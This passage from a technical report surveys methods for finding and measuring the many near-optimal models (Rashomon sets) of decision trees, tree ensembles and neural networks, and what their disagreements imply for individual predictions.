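| FICO loan data | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 |

The size of the set does not depend only on the number of examples. The voting data have only one near-optimal tree, even with the wider tolerance. This is probably because the tolerance is proportional to the best tree's score, which is low when the tree is very accurate. If that score were 0.06, for example, the threshold would be only 0.009 higher, which is less than the penalty for one extra leaf.

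The trees in a set can also have very different structures. On the Monk2 dataset, near-optimal trees start with many different questions, and even the ten best vary in structure. The trees for the bar coupon data are more alike, since the most important feature in every good tree is how often a person goes to bars.

A complete list also helps explain Breiman's observation that removing 2 to 3% of the data can produce a quite different tree. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes $m$ of the $n$ examples, the best tree for the remaining data is already in the Rashomon set for the full data, as long as

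$$\epsilon \ge \frac{2m}{n \times \text{Obj}(t_{\text{best}})}.$$

If the best score is 0.20 and 1% of the examples are removed, a tolerance of 0.10 is enough for the original list to contain the new optimal tree, which may look very different from the old one. The theorem covers only optimal trees, and a greedy method such as CART can return a worse one.

### Why sampling finds so few of the trees

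A simpler way to collect good trees might be to train many of them on slightly different data. Xin and colleagues tried this with the same amount of time that TreeFARMS needed. They drew trees from a random forest, which trains each tree using a random resample of the data and random subsets of the features, and also ran CART and GOSDT on resamples. They also tried BART, which draws trees at random, favouring those that are more probable under a statistical model given the data.

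Most of the trees fell outside the Rashomon set. In one comparison, only 196 of the 767 distinct trees from a random forest qualified. On COMPAS, the random forest found roughly 200 qualifying trees, less than 0.1% of the set, at a rate of about 69 per second. On Monk2, BART produced 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds and the other methods produced about 20,000, but almost none qualified.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods, because only GOSDT is designed to minimise the score that defines the set. Random forests, for example, deliberately use varied, individually weaker trees because they average the results. Even so, these common methods would almost never produce most of the trees in the set.

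### Faster lists and partial lists

TreeFARMS requires the user to choose the tolerance in advance, and a value slightly too high can produce billions of trees. It also returns nothing useful if it runs out of time, because it does not find the best trees first.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by generating the trees in order, starting with the best. A user can stop after 100 trees, or after a minute, and none of the remaining trees will be better than those already generated.

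SORTeD keeps a sorted list of solutions for each branch and extends a list only when it needs another solution. Suppose the best two solutions on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the best two on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The score of a whole tree is the sum of its two sides, so the best tree scores 0.20. Using the second-best solution on the left gives 0.50, and using the second-best on the right gives 0.42. SORTeD returns the tree that scores 0.42 next and keeps the other in a queue.

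Most of the speed comes from a shortcut for the bottom two levels of the tree. The program counts how many positive and negative examples have each pair of features. It finds the remaining counts by subtraction, such as the number of examples with the first feature but not the second. It can then calculate the errors of every two-level tree from these counts, without splitting the data again.

Arslan and colleagues compared the two programs on 30 datasets, with sets of up to a million trees and a limit of 300 seconds. SORTeD was up to 100 times faster and used up to ten times less memory. They also tested whether a short list of trees is enough to rank the features by importance. On 26 of 29 datasets, the top 100 trees gave nearly the same five most important features as the top 10,000. The single best tree did so on 19. For the full ranking of features, even the top 100 trees agreed closely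 with the top 10,000 on only 17 datasets.

PRAXIS, the algorithm of Heile and colleagues, is much faster than exact methods but may miss some near-optimal trees. An exact method discards a split only after proving that it cannot lead to a good tree. PRAXIS instead uses a quick method to build one reasonably good tree on each side of the split, and discards the split if the two trees' scores add up to more than the threshold. When it later finds a better tree on one side, it relaxes the limit on the other side and searches again.

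Every tree that PRAXIS returns can be checked against the threshold, so false entries are easy to avoid. But it can miss trees when the quick method does badly on a branch where a good tree exists. Heile and colleagues measured its recall, the share of the true set it recovers, on 22 datasets where an exact method could finish. Average recall over five resamples was at least 98.4% on every dataset and 100% on most.

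The following figures are for trees with up to five levels, $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$. This COMPAS version has more features than the one Xin and colleagues used, so the times are not comparable with theirs.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.2 GB | 0.09 s, 0.1 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.3 GB |
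| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 12.5 s, 2.9 GB | 365 s, 3.3 GB | 1.2 s, 0.9 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.3 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 min, 22 GB |

TreeFARMS was faster than SORTeD on the taxi dataset, the diabetes dataset and one other. The recall of PRAXIS on Higgs is unknown because there is no complete list of near-optimal trees to compare its output with. The trees it misses are probably mostly ones whose questions are useful only in combination, since a quick method easily overlooks those. Missing them could make a measure such as ambiguity slightly too low, because ambiguity depends on whether even one model disagrees.

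### How much a small set can reveal

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much equally good models disagree about each person. Their conflict ratio is the share of models that give a person the less common prediction, ranging from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly.

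Most kinds of model have no equivalent of TreeFARMS, so Frohnapfel and colleagues tested a substitute that takes little computation. They trained trees on different resamples of the data, varied the training settings and kept the trees that were accurate enough. On COMPAS, 500 such trees gave an ambiguity of 0.480, about 8% below the 0.520 from the complete TreeFARMS set of more than two million trees.

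This is consistent with Xin and colleagues' finding that sampling misses nearly all of the Rashomon set, because the two results measure different things. A person counts towards ambiguity if at least one tree gives them a different prediction from the reference, so finding more trees that do so doesn't change the count. Many trees also have different shapes but give each person the same prediction.

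The small sets were less reliable for measuring how strongly the models disagree. They overestimated the share of people with high conflict ratios on COMPAS and on a dataset of student dropouts, and tended to underestimate it on a European survey. One reason is that a complete list gives every tree equal weight, while retraining produces some trees more often than others. Which weighting is more useful depends on the question. A bank that wants to know whether another routine training run would have changed a decision needs the weighting that retraining gives.

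Variation in the training data was essential. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues made half of the points impossible to classify, so that an ideal set of models would split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 trees on the same data, changing only the settings and the random seed, and these trees agreed far too often. A set of 200 trees trained on resamples of the data came much closer to an even split.

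All these comparisons are in-distribution tests, and a small set might miss far more of the possible disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

### Uncertain leaves and uncertain shapes

Two trees can give different predictions for the same person because their splits differ, or because they have the same splits but different values in their leaves. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) separates these two sources. It starts from label noise, meaning that the same borrowers could, by chance, have had different labels.

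Leaf regret is the variance of a leaf's value when the shape of the tree stays the same. If a leaf contains $n_L$ training examples and each has probability $p$ of a positive label, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n_L}.$$

The variance of a leaf's value can never exceed $1/(4n_L)$, where $n_L$ is the number of training examples in the leaf, so values are least certain in leaves with few examples. With $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is about 16 percentage points for ten examples and 1.6 points for 1,000.

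The true $p$ is unknown, so Cavus replaces it with the share of positive labels observed in the leaf. This works well in large leaves, but in small ones the estimated regret can be far too low. Suppose a leaf has three examples and the true probability is 0.8. There is a 51% chance that all three labels are positive, in which case the estimated leaf regret is zero even though the true standard deviation is 23 percentage points.

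Structural regret is the variance that comes from changes in the tree's shape. Cavus estimates it by retraining the tree on resampled data, so it describes what a training method tends to produce rather than everything in a Rashomon set. On three financial datasets, structural regret was much larger than leaf regret:

| Dataset | Average leaf regret | Average structural regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
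| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 |
| Home equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 |

The resampling procedure Cavus describes changes the leaf values along with the shape, so the structural figures may include some leaf noise. Even if they include all of the leaf regret, subtracting it would only reduce each ratio by one, and the shape would still matter much more than the leaf values on average. But these averages mostly cover leaves with many training examples, so the values in a few small leaves could still be very uncertain.

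Requiring more examples per leaf reduces leaf regret, but Cavus found that it also makes the predicted probabilities less accurate, because larger leaves group dissimilar people together. Another option is to withhold predictions for the people with the highest regret. On a German credit dataset, this raised the share of positive cases that the tree identified from 92% to 100%. On several other datasets, the share fell sharply towards zero. Cavus interprets this as a sign that the positive predictions there are arbitrary. A simpler explanation is that $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is close to zero, so if positive cases are rare, the most stable predictions are mostly negative.

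The supposedly complete lists also omit some near-optimal trees with small leaves. TreeFARMS always gives a leaf the majority label of its examples, so it excludes trees that differ from the listed ones only in having the opposite label in one leaf. In COMPAS, which has 6,907 examples, flipping the label of a leaf whose five examples all agree would raise the error rate by only 0.07 percentage points. Many such changes would fit within the earlier example's threshold of two points above the best score. PRAXIS instead evaluates both labels for each leaf.

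## Random forests and boosted trees where training data are missing

A computer can list every near-optimal version of one small tree, but not of a tree ensemble, which combines many trees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes listing a Rashomon set, the set of all near-optimal models, as generally intractable. A common substitute, which Banerjee and colleagues use, is to run the training algorithm many times and reject any model whose error is too high. Tree ensembles allow better options because their output is a sum or average of leaf values.

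Random forests use bagging, training each tree separately on a resample of the data and averaging the outputs. Boosting builds the trees one after another. It starts with a constant, such as the average target, and fits each new tree to the remaining errors, called residuals. Suppose a house sold for $300,000 and the constant is $250,000. The first tree's target for that house is $50,000, and if it outputs $30,000, the second tree's target is $20,000. The final prediction is the constant plus the outputs of all the trees. Each output is usually multiplied by a learning rate below 1 so that each tree corrects only part of the error.

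### Combinations of leaves without data

Training creates leaves by splitting groups of examples, so every leaf normally contains some data. But an ensemble's prediction depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls this combination an output configuration. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as people under 50 who are at least 200 cm tall. A combination covers the overlap of its leaves' boxes, and the ensemble gives the same output everywhere in that overlap.

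Most combinations of leaves contain no training data. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) calculates that ten trees with 64 leaves each have $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, potential combinations. Some of these are impossible to reach. In an example from *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022), one leaf requires a feature to be below 3 and another requires it to be above 4. The combinations that matter here are the ones that new inputs could reach but no training example did.

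In an invented example, a model adds the outputs of two trees, each with one split. The first tree outputs $a_0$ when feature 1 is 0 and $a_1$ when it is 1. The second outputs $b_0$ or $b_1$ in the same way, depending on feature 2. The two features are always equal in the training data, so there are examples only in the cells (0,0) and (1,1), with targets 1 and 3.

| Cell | Target | Prediction with $a=(0,1)$, $b=(1,2)$ | Prediction with $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,3)$ |
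|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0,1) | no data | 2 | 4 |
| (1,0) | no data | 2 | 0 |

All four leaves contain data and both sets of leaf values fit perfectly, but the predictions differ in both empty cells. The predictions in the two empty cells sum to $a_0+b_1+a_1+b_0$, which is also the sum for the two occupied cells, so it must equal 4. Changing the leaf values to raise the prediction in one empty cell while keeping the perfect fit therefore lowers it in the other by the same amount.

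### Which predictions are free

For an ensemble of any size, let $Z$ be a matrix with a row for each training example and a column for each leaf in the ensemble. An entry is 1 if the example falls in that leaf and 0 otherwise. If $v$ is the list of leaf values, the outputs on the training data are $Zv$. In the illustration,

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (a_0, a_1, b_0, b_1)^{\top}.$$

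For a random forest, the entries are divided by the number of trees. *Memory-Efficient Global Refinement of Decision-Tree Ensembles and its Application to Face Alignment* (2017) uses the same linear form to refit all of an ensemble's leaf values together.

Adding any $u$ in the null space of $Z$, where $Zu = 0$, to the leaf values $v$ leaves every training output unchanged. A new input has its own list of zeros and ones, $z$, and its prediction changes by $z \cdot u$. This change is zero for every such $u$ if $z$ lies in the row space of $Z$, meaning that $z$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $Z$. The prediction can therefore vary only if $z$ lies outside the row space.

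The null space in the illustration has two dimensions. The direction $(1,1,-1,-1)$ raises both values in the first tree and lowers both in the second by the same amount, so no prediction changes. The direction $(1,-1,-1,1)$ raises the prediction in cell (0,1) by 2 and lowers it in cell (1,0) by 2. This second vector is the difference between the two solutions in the table.

An empty cell is not always free. Suppose one more training example falls in cell (0,1), with target 2.5. Cell (1,0) still has no data, but its prediction must now be $1 + 3 - 2.5 = 1.5$, because

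$$(0,1,1,0) = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) - (1,0,0,1).$$

The number of empty combinations is therefore a poor guide to the amount of slack, which depends on how many leaves there are compared with the number of independent combinations in the data. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have only 640 leaf values. Nine independent directions only shift constants between trees, as in the illustration, so at most 631 affect any prediction. If the trees' shapes are fixed, 631 suitable examples could determine the output for all $10^{18}$ combinations. By contrast, 1,000 trees with eight leaves each have 8,000 leaf values, and up to 7,001 independent directions can affect predictions. A training set of 500 examples can determine at most 500 of them.

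*YASENN* (2018), which uses tree ensembles to explain neural networks, suggests treating an input as a possible anomaly if its sequence of leaves matches none in the training set. Such an input may be unusual, but the training data may still fully determine its prediction.

A combination with very little data can be almost as free as an empty one. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show that if a model's output is linear in its weights and the loss is the squared error, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best fit. This applies to leaf values if the tree shapes are fixed. In the illustration with three occupied cells, if a cell contains $n_c$ of the $n$ training examples, a tolerance of $\epsilon$ allows its prediction to move by up to

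$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon n}{n_c}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 3.2 for a cell with one example and 0.32 for a cell with 100.

Tree shape is another source of underspecification, which $Z$ does not capture. If both trees in the illustration split on feature 1, they can fit the data just as well while predicting 1 in cell (0,1) and 3 in cell (1,0). Split thresholds can also vary. If no training example is between 40 and 45 years old, a split at 41 and a split at 44 divide the training data identically but send a 42-year-old down different branches.

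Training still picks one solution. With a penalty on the squares of the leaf values, both trees get the values (0.5, 1.5), and the model predicts 2 in both empty cells. If the two occupied cells have equally many examples, boosting with a learning rate of 1 starts with the constant 2, and the first tree corrects this by −1 and +1, which leaves no error for the second tree to correct. The model then predicts 1 in cell (0,1) and 3 in cell (1,0) if the first tree uses feature 1, and the reverse if it uses feature 2. The features are identical in the training data, so the random seed may decide which one the tree uses.

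A random forest sets each leaf's value separately, using only the training examples in that leaf, so the resamples and splits fully determine the values. The variation between forests comes from which trees they contain.

### The lowest and highest prediction of a forest

Laberge and colleagues use this fact to search a huge number of forests at once. They train 1,000 trees with different seeds, then consider every forest that contains at least $m$ of them. There are too many forests to list, since 1,000 trees have $2^{1000}-1$ non-empty subsets, but to find the lowest prediction for a given input, they only need to sort the trees' outputs and average the $m$ smallest. Adding another tree could not lower that average, because its output would be at least as large as those already included. Averaging the $m$ largest outputs gives the highest prediction.

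For example, suppose five trees output 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a forest must contain at least three of them. There are 16 such forests. The lowest prediction is the average of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which is about 0.37, and the highest is the average of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which is 0.70.

A smaller $m$ allows more forests but also worse ones. To choose it, Laberge and colleagues calculate a pessimistic bound on the loss. For each example, they find the largest loss that any allowed forest could have, and then they average these worst cases:

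$$\epsilon^+(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{h} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $h$ ranges over all forests with at least $m$ trees. The bound uses the worst forest for each example, which may do well on other examples, so no single forest can have a higher average loss than the bound. They choose the smallest $m$ that keeps the bound within the tolerance. Every forest they consider is therefore within the tolerance, but they may leave out many others that are too.

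Laberge and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with one input, where the target followed a quadratic curve plus noise. Under the tolerance they used, each forest had to include at least 691 of the 1,000 trees. The gap between the lowest and highest predictions was wider near the ends of the input range, where there were few examples. They attribute this to resampling, since some trees were trained without the examples near the ends.

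They then used census data from 1994 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Allowing an error bound of 17%, about three percentage points above the best test error, required at least 798 trees. Three people who did earn more than $50,000 had these ranges of predicted probability:

| Person | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.038 | 0.196 |

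With a cutoff of 0.5, the choice of forest could change the prediction for the second person, but not for the other two. The third person would always get the wrong prediction.

These ranges are narrow partly because the forests share most of their trees. Any two forests with at least 798 trees from the same 1,000 have at least 596 in common. If each tree outputs a number between 0 and 1, the range cannot be wider than $202/798$, or about 0.25. The second person's range of 0.21 is close to that limit, so the individual trees' outputs for that person must differ widely.

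The bound on the error also keeps predictive multiplicity low. A person counts as an error if even one allowed forest misclassifies them, so a bound three percentage points above the best error means that only about 3% of people can go from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Ambiguity in the full Rashomon set could be far higher. The ranges that Laberge and colleagues find are therefore real, but the ranges across the full set may be much wider.

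They were mainly interested in which features influence a prediction, which led them to one claim that seems too strong. For the third person, a woman, they found that gender had almost no influence in any of the forests. They suggest that a company could argue in court that there is no chance any of its models relied on gender in her case. But the result only covers forests from one training recipe and pool of trees. A model could also use gender indirectly through another feature, relationship, which distinguishes husbands from wives.

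### Mixing boosted trees from different rounds

Choosing subsets of trees doesn't work well for boosting, because each tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Hsu, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *RashomonGB*, instead train several alternatives for each position in the sequence:

1. Start with a constant and calculate the residuals.
2. Train $m$ trees on these residuals with different seeds, keeping only trees whose loss is within a set tolerance.
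3. Calculate new residuals and train another $m$ trees on them, and repeat this for $T$ rounds.
4. Build each final model by taking one tree from every round and adding them to the constant.

This requires training $m \times T$ trees, as many as training $m$ complete boosted models from scratch. But choosing one tree from each round gives $m^T$ possible models. For example, with two alternatives in each of three rounds, six trees give eight models, whereas ordinary retraining would give two.

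In most of their experiments, Hsu and colleagues trained ten trees in each of ten rounds. They then picked two at random from each round. Mixing these across rounds gave $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models, compared with ten from retraining. Using three per round would have given about 59,000, more than they could store. On a census dataset with 1.3 million training examples, training took about 55 seconds with either method. After that, each retrained model took 0.4 seconds to obtain, and each mixed one took 0.03 seconds.

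The mixed models should fit well if the alternatives in a round leave similar residuals. Hsu and colleagues argue that the tolerances add up, so that trees within $\epsilon$ of the best in each of $T$ rounds form a model within $T\epsilon$ of the best overall, but this does not always hold. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent features that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the target be $x+y$. In the first round, a tree that outputs $x$ and a tree that outputs $y$ are equally good, with a mean squared error of 1. If the first round picks the tree that outputs $x$, the second round learns $y$, and the sum is exactly right. Replacing the first tree with the one that outputs $y$ gives $2y$, which has a mean squared error of 2, the same as always predicting zero.

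The final models therefore need a separate check. Hsu and colleagues compare models under a common limit on the final loss, so their measurements do not depend on this argument. But the problem might help explain one of their less favourable results. On a smaller census dataset, mixing gave models with higher losses than retraining did with five rounds, although it worked better than retraining with two or ten.

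### What the information bound says

Hsu and colleagues also relate the Rashomon effect to how much information the trained model contains about its training data. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, a trained model's expected loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{2I(S;H)}{\rho}+\ln\frac{4}{\rho}\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{4}{\rho}}.$$

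Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\sigma$ describes how much the loss can vary. $I(S;H)$ is the mutual information between the dataset and the model, which is zero if the model does not depend on the data. The allowed gap shrinks as the dataset grows and widens as the model depends more on the particular sample. For boosting, they add the gaps for all the rounds, which relies on the same questionable step as before.

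The bound can be very loose. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 ($\sigma = 0.5$), there are 10,000 examples, and the mutual information is 1 in each round. For ten rounds and an overall confidence of 90%, $\rho$ must be 0.01. The gap is then about 0.22 per round and 2.2 in total, which is more than the loss can vary.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that the residuals contain at least as much relevant information in later rounds as in earlier ones, so the upper bound on the loss gap grows. They infer that more boosting could increase predictive multiplicity. But a larger bound does not show that there are more good models or that they disagree more. More direct support comes from a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features, in which the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the models gave to the same input increased over ten rounds.

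### Results for mixed boosted models

The study used more than 20 datasets, but each finding comes from only some of them. Hsu and colleagues measured predictive multiplicity on six tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, where they boosted neural networks instead of trees. On the large census dataset and a credit-card dataset, mixing revealed more disagreement than retraining on every measure, with the same amount of training and the same limit on the loss. On a dataset about contraceptive use, only one retrained model met the strictest limits, so retraining showed no disagreement. When they relaxed the limit, the two methods gave similar estimates.

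A method that supplies 1,024 models inevitably has some advantage over one that supplies ten. For example, the largest difference between any two scores can only increase as models are added. For measures based on extremes, a larger estimate is better because any sample underestimates them. For measures of how often models disagree, a larger estimate is not necessarily better, because the result depends on how the models are weighted, as it did for single trees.

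Mixed models are also similar to one another, since they all use trees trained on the same sequence of residuals. Hsu and colleagues call mixing a local search and retraining a global one. On three of the tabular datasets, retraining found more varied scores than mixing did when the limit on the loss was loose. Mixing also found little variety when Hsu and colleagues boosted linear regressions, which they consider too simple to provide diverse alternatives.

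A large set of models can make it easier to find one with another desirable property. Hsu and colleagues looked for fairer models on two datasets, using a measure of how much error rates differ between racial groups. On the smaller census dataset, the most accurate retrained model was about 84.5% accurate and had a difference of 0.01. Mixing produced a model with a difference close to zero and accuracy less than 1% lower. They compared the models on the test data, so the score of the best of the 1,024 may be partly due to luck.

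They tested ways to reduce disagreement on 18 datasets. The more effective one averages 20 randomly chosen trees within each round. On a dataset of epileptic seizures, their measure of disagreement fell from 0.208 to 0.041, while accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points. However, this method makes the model 20 times larger. The tests were also in-distribution, and none separately examined inputs that reach empty combinations of leaves.

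### Parameter changes that leave every prediction unchanged

Some differences between ensembles don't change the output for any input, such as when a constant is moved from one tree to another. Kanoh and Sugiyama (2024), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Differentiable Tree Ensembles*, study other such differences in soft trees. A soft split sends part of an input left and the rest right, in proportions that change smoothly with the parameters, so the whole ensemble can be trained by gradient descent, like a neural network.

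They identify three kinds of change that preserve the function:

- **Reordering the trees.** The output is a sum, so the order doesn't matter.
- **Flipping a split.** Reversing the signs of a split's parameters swaps the proportions going left and right. Swapping the two branches as well restores the original function.
- **Reordering the splits.** This works for oblivious trees, which use the same split everywhere at a given depth. Two levels can change places if the leaves move accordingly.

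An ordinary tree with $D$ full levels of splits has $2^{2^D-1}$ equivalent versions from flips alone, or eight for two levels and 32,768 for four. An oblivious tree has $2^D D!$ versions from flips and reordered splits, or 384 for four levels. The trees in an ensemble of $M$ trees can also be in any of $M!$ orders. The constant shift is not on Kanoh and Sugiyama's list, but it works for soft trees too, because the proportions reaching a tree's leaves always add up to 1.

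These equivalent versions make it hard to compare two sets of parameters. Suppose a tree has a split with weight 1 and leaf values 0 and 1. Changing the weight to −1 and swapping the leaf values gives the same function. But averaging the two sets of parameters gives a weight of 0 and two leaf values of 0.5, so the tree outputs 0.5 for every input.

Kanoh and Sugiyama trained pairs of ensembles with different seeds on 16 datasets and measured how much accuracy fell when they blended the parameters. They compared direct blending with blending after rearranging one ensemble to match the other. For 256 trees with two levels of splits, the largest drops in test accuracy, in percentage points, were on average:

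| Type of tree | No matching | Matching the order of trees | Matching all listed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Oblivious | 7.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Much of the apparent distance between separately trained ensembles therefore comes from equivalent ways of writing similar functions. With three levels, the drops in accuracy after full matching were somewhat larger, at 0.7 and 0.5 points. But these figures measure only accuracy, so two ensembles could be blended with almost no loss of accuracy and still give different predictions for many inputs.

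## Measuring the slack around a trained neural network

When the tree shapes in an ensemble are fixed, the null space of one matrix contains every change to the leaf values that preserves the training outputs. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so no single matrix describes its slack exactly. Near the trained weights, however, the curvature of the loss gives an approximate equivalent, which researchers can use to estimate how firmly the data determine a particular prediction. To examine models farther away, they change the weights at random or deliberately search for a different model.

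### Curvature and flat directions

At the bottom of a valley in the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, but the sides may rise steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes this curvature:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

Each entry is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. The two-weight model from the start of the report has the loss $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, so all four entries are 2.

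The table is easier to interpret after a change of axes. Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions $\xi_1, \xi_2, \dots$, called eigenvectors, and each has its own curvature $\lambda_j$, called an eigenvalue. A small step $\Delta$ away from the minimum raises the loss by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j\,(\xi_j\cdot\Delta)^2,$$

where $\xi_j\cdot\Delta$ is how far the step goes along direction $j$. In the two-weight model, the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has eigenvalue 4 and the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ has eigenvalue 0. A step of length 0.1 along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the loss by 0.02. A step of any length along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves it at zero.

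A direction whose Hessian eigenvalue is close to zero is flat, and deep networks usually have a great many of these. But the Hessian only describes the loss very close to the trained weights. A direction can look flat there and still lead to a much worse model further out, just as $w^4$ has no curvature at $w=0$ but rises quickly further from zero.

### The local-ensemble score

A flat direction creates slack in a prediction only if moving along it changes that prediction. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, turn this into a score for each input. They first calculate the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, $g(x)$, which lists how fast the prediction for input $x$ would change as each weight changed. They then keep only the part of $g(x)$ that lies in the flat directions and take its length:

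$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \lVert U_m^{\top} g(x)\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j>m} \big(\xi_j\cdot g(x)\big)^2}.$$

The eigenvectors are in order of decreasing curvature. The first $m$ count as steep, and the matrix $U_m$ contains the others.

In the two-weight model, the output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, so its gradient with respect to the weights is the input $(x_1,x_2)$. The only flat direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The score for an input $(a,b)$ is therefore $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$, which agrees with the earlier finding that the prediction varies by $t(a-b)$. The score is about 0.71 for the input $(1,0)$ and zero for $(2,2)$.

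The name refers to an imaginary collection of networks, each made by nudging the trained weights at random, with standard deviation $s$ in every direction, and then removing the part of the nudge that lies in a steep direction. These networks all have nearly the same training loss. To a first approximation, the standard deviation of their predictions for $x$ is $s$ times the score, so there is no need to build them.

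The two-weight model also suggests why the score might predict the effect of retraining with new seeds. Gradient descent never changes $w_1-w_2$, so the starting weights' component along the flat direction stays the same throughout training. If each starting weight has standard deviation $s$, the prediction for (1,0) has standard deviation $0.71s$ across seeds, which is exactly $s$ times the score. In a real network this relationship can only be approximate, because the flat directions change as the weights move and different runs can end in different valleys.

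The score is a rate of change per unit of movement in the weights, so it doesn't give the range of possible predictions. It also depends on how the model's parameters are defined. If we replace $w_2$ with $v = w_2/10$ and write the output as $w_1x_1 + 10vx_2$, the model can represent the same functions, but the score for (1,0) rises from 0.71 to almost 1. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing inputs to the same network.

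### Why inverting the Hessian breaks down

Older ways of estimating uncertainty also use the Hessian, but they divide by the eigenvalues. The Laplace approximation, for example, treats the loss as if it came from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights, and estimates the variance of a prediction as

$$g^{\top}H^{-1}g = \sum_j \frac{(\xi_j\cdot g)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Influence functions estimate how the trained weights would shift if some training examples counted for more or less. Methods based on them also need the inverse $H^{-1}$.

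The division makes sense in principle, because the parameters can move further in directions where the loss curves less. If the loss may rise by $\epsilon$ and the quadratic approximation holds, a prediction can change by up to $\sqrt{2\epsilon\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g}$. For the input (1,1) and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives 0.1, the same limit as in the earlier discussion of Rashomon sets. For (1,0), one term is $0.5/0$, so the formula correctly puts no limit on the prediction.

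The formula becomes much less useful for large networks. They have many eigenvalues near zero, and most inputs have a small component or more along some of the corresponding directions. The terms with the smallest eigenvalues then dominate the sum, and these eigenvalues are the hardest to estimate. If the true value is $10^{-6}$ and the estimate is $10^{-7}$, the term is ten times too large. Training also rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so some eigenvalues may be slightly negative, which can make the estimated variance negative. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue avoids the worst errors, but the result then depends heavily on the constant.

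Madras and colleagues ignore the steep directions and do not divide by the eigenvalues. They treat tiny eigenvalues as direct evidence that the data leave something undetermined, whereas other methods treat them as a numerical problem. The drawback is that their score gives a slightly curved direction the same weight as a perfectly flat one.

### Finding the steep directions

One of the networks that Madras and colleagues tested, a classifier for photographs of faces, has 1.37 million parameters. Its Hessian has about 1.9 trillion entries, which would take up 7.5 terabytes at four bytes each. But a program can multiply the Hessian by any chosen vector without writing out the table, and the Lanczos iteration needs only these products:

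1. Start with a random direction and multiply it by the Hessian. This stretches the parts that lie along steep directions the most.
2. Subtract anything that lies along the directions collected so far, scale the rest to length 1 and add it to the collection.
3. Multiply the newest direction by the Hessian and repeat. After about $m$ rounds, a small calculation within the collection gives good estimates of the $m$ steepest directions.

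Every direction perpendicular to these counts as flat, so the score is the length of what remains of $g(x)$ after subtracting its steep part. This avoids calculating the flat directions. In the two-weight model, multiplying $(a,b)$ by the Hessian gives $(2a+2b,\ 2a+2b)$, so a single step gives the steep direction unless $a=-b$. For the input (1,0), the steep part is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5), whose length is 0.71.

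A developer can find the steep directions once and reuse them for every new input. Memory is the main constraint. For the face classifier, Madras and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds, and storing that many directions takes about 16 gigabytes. Storing the same number for a language model with 7 billion parameters would take 84 terabytes.

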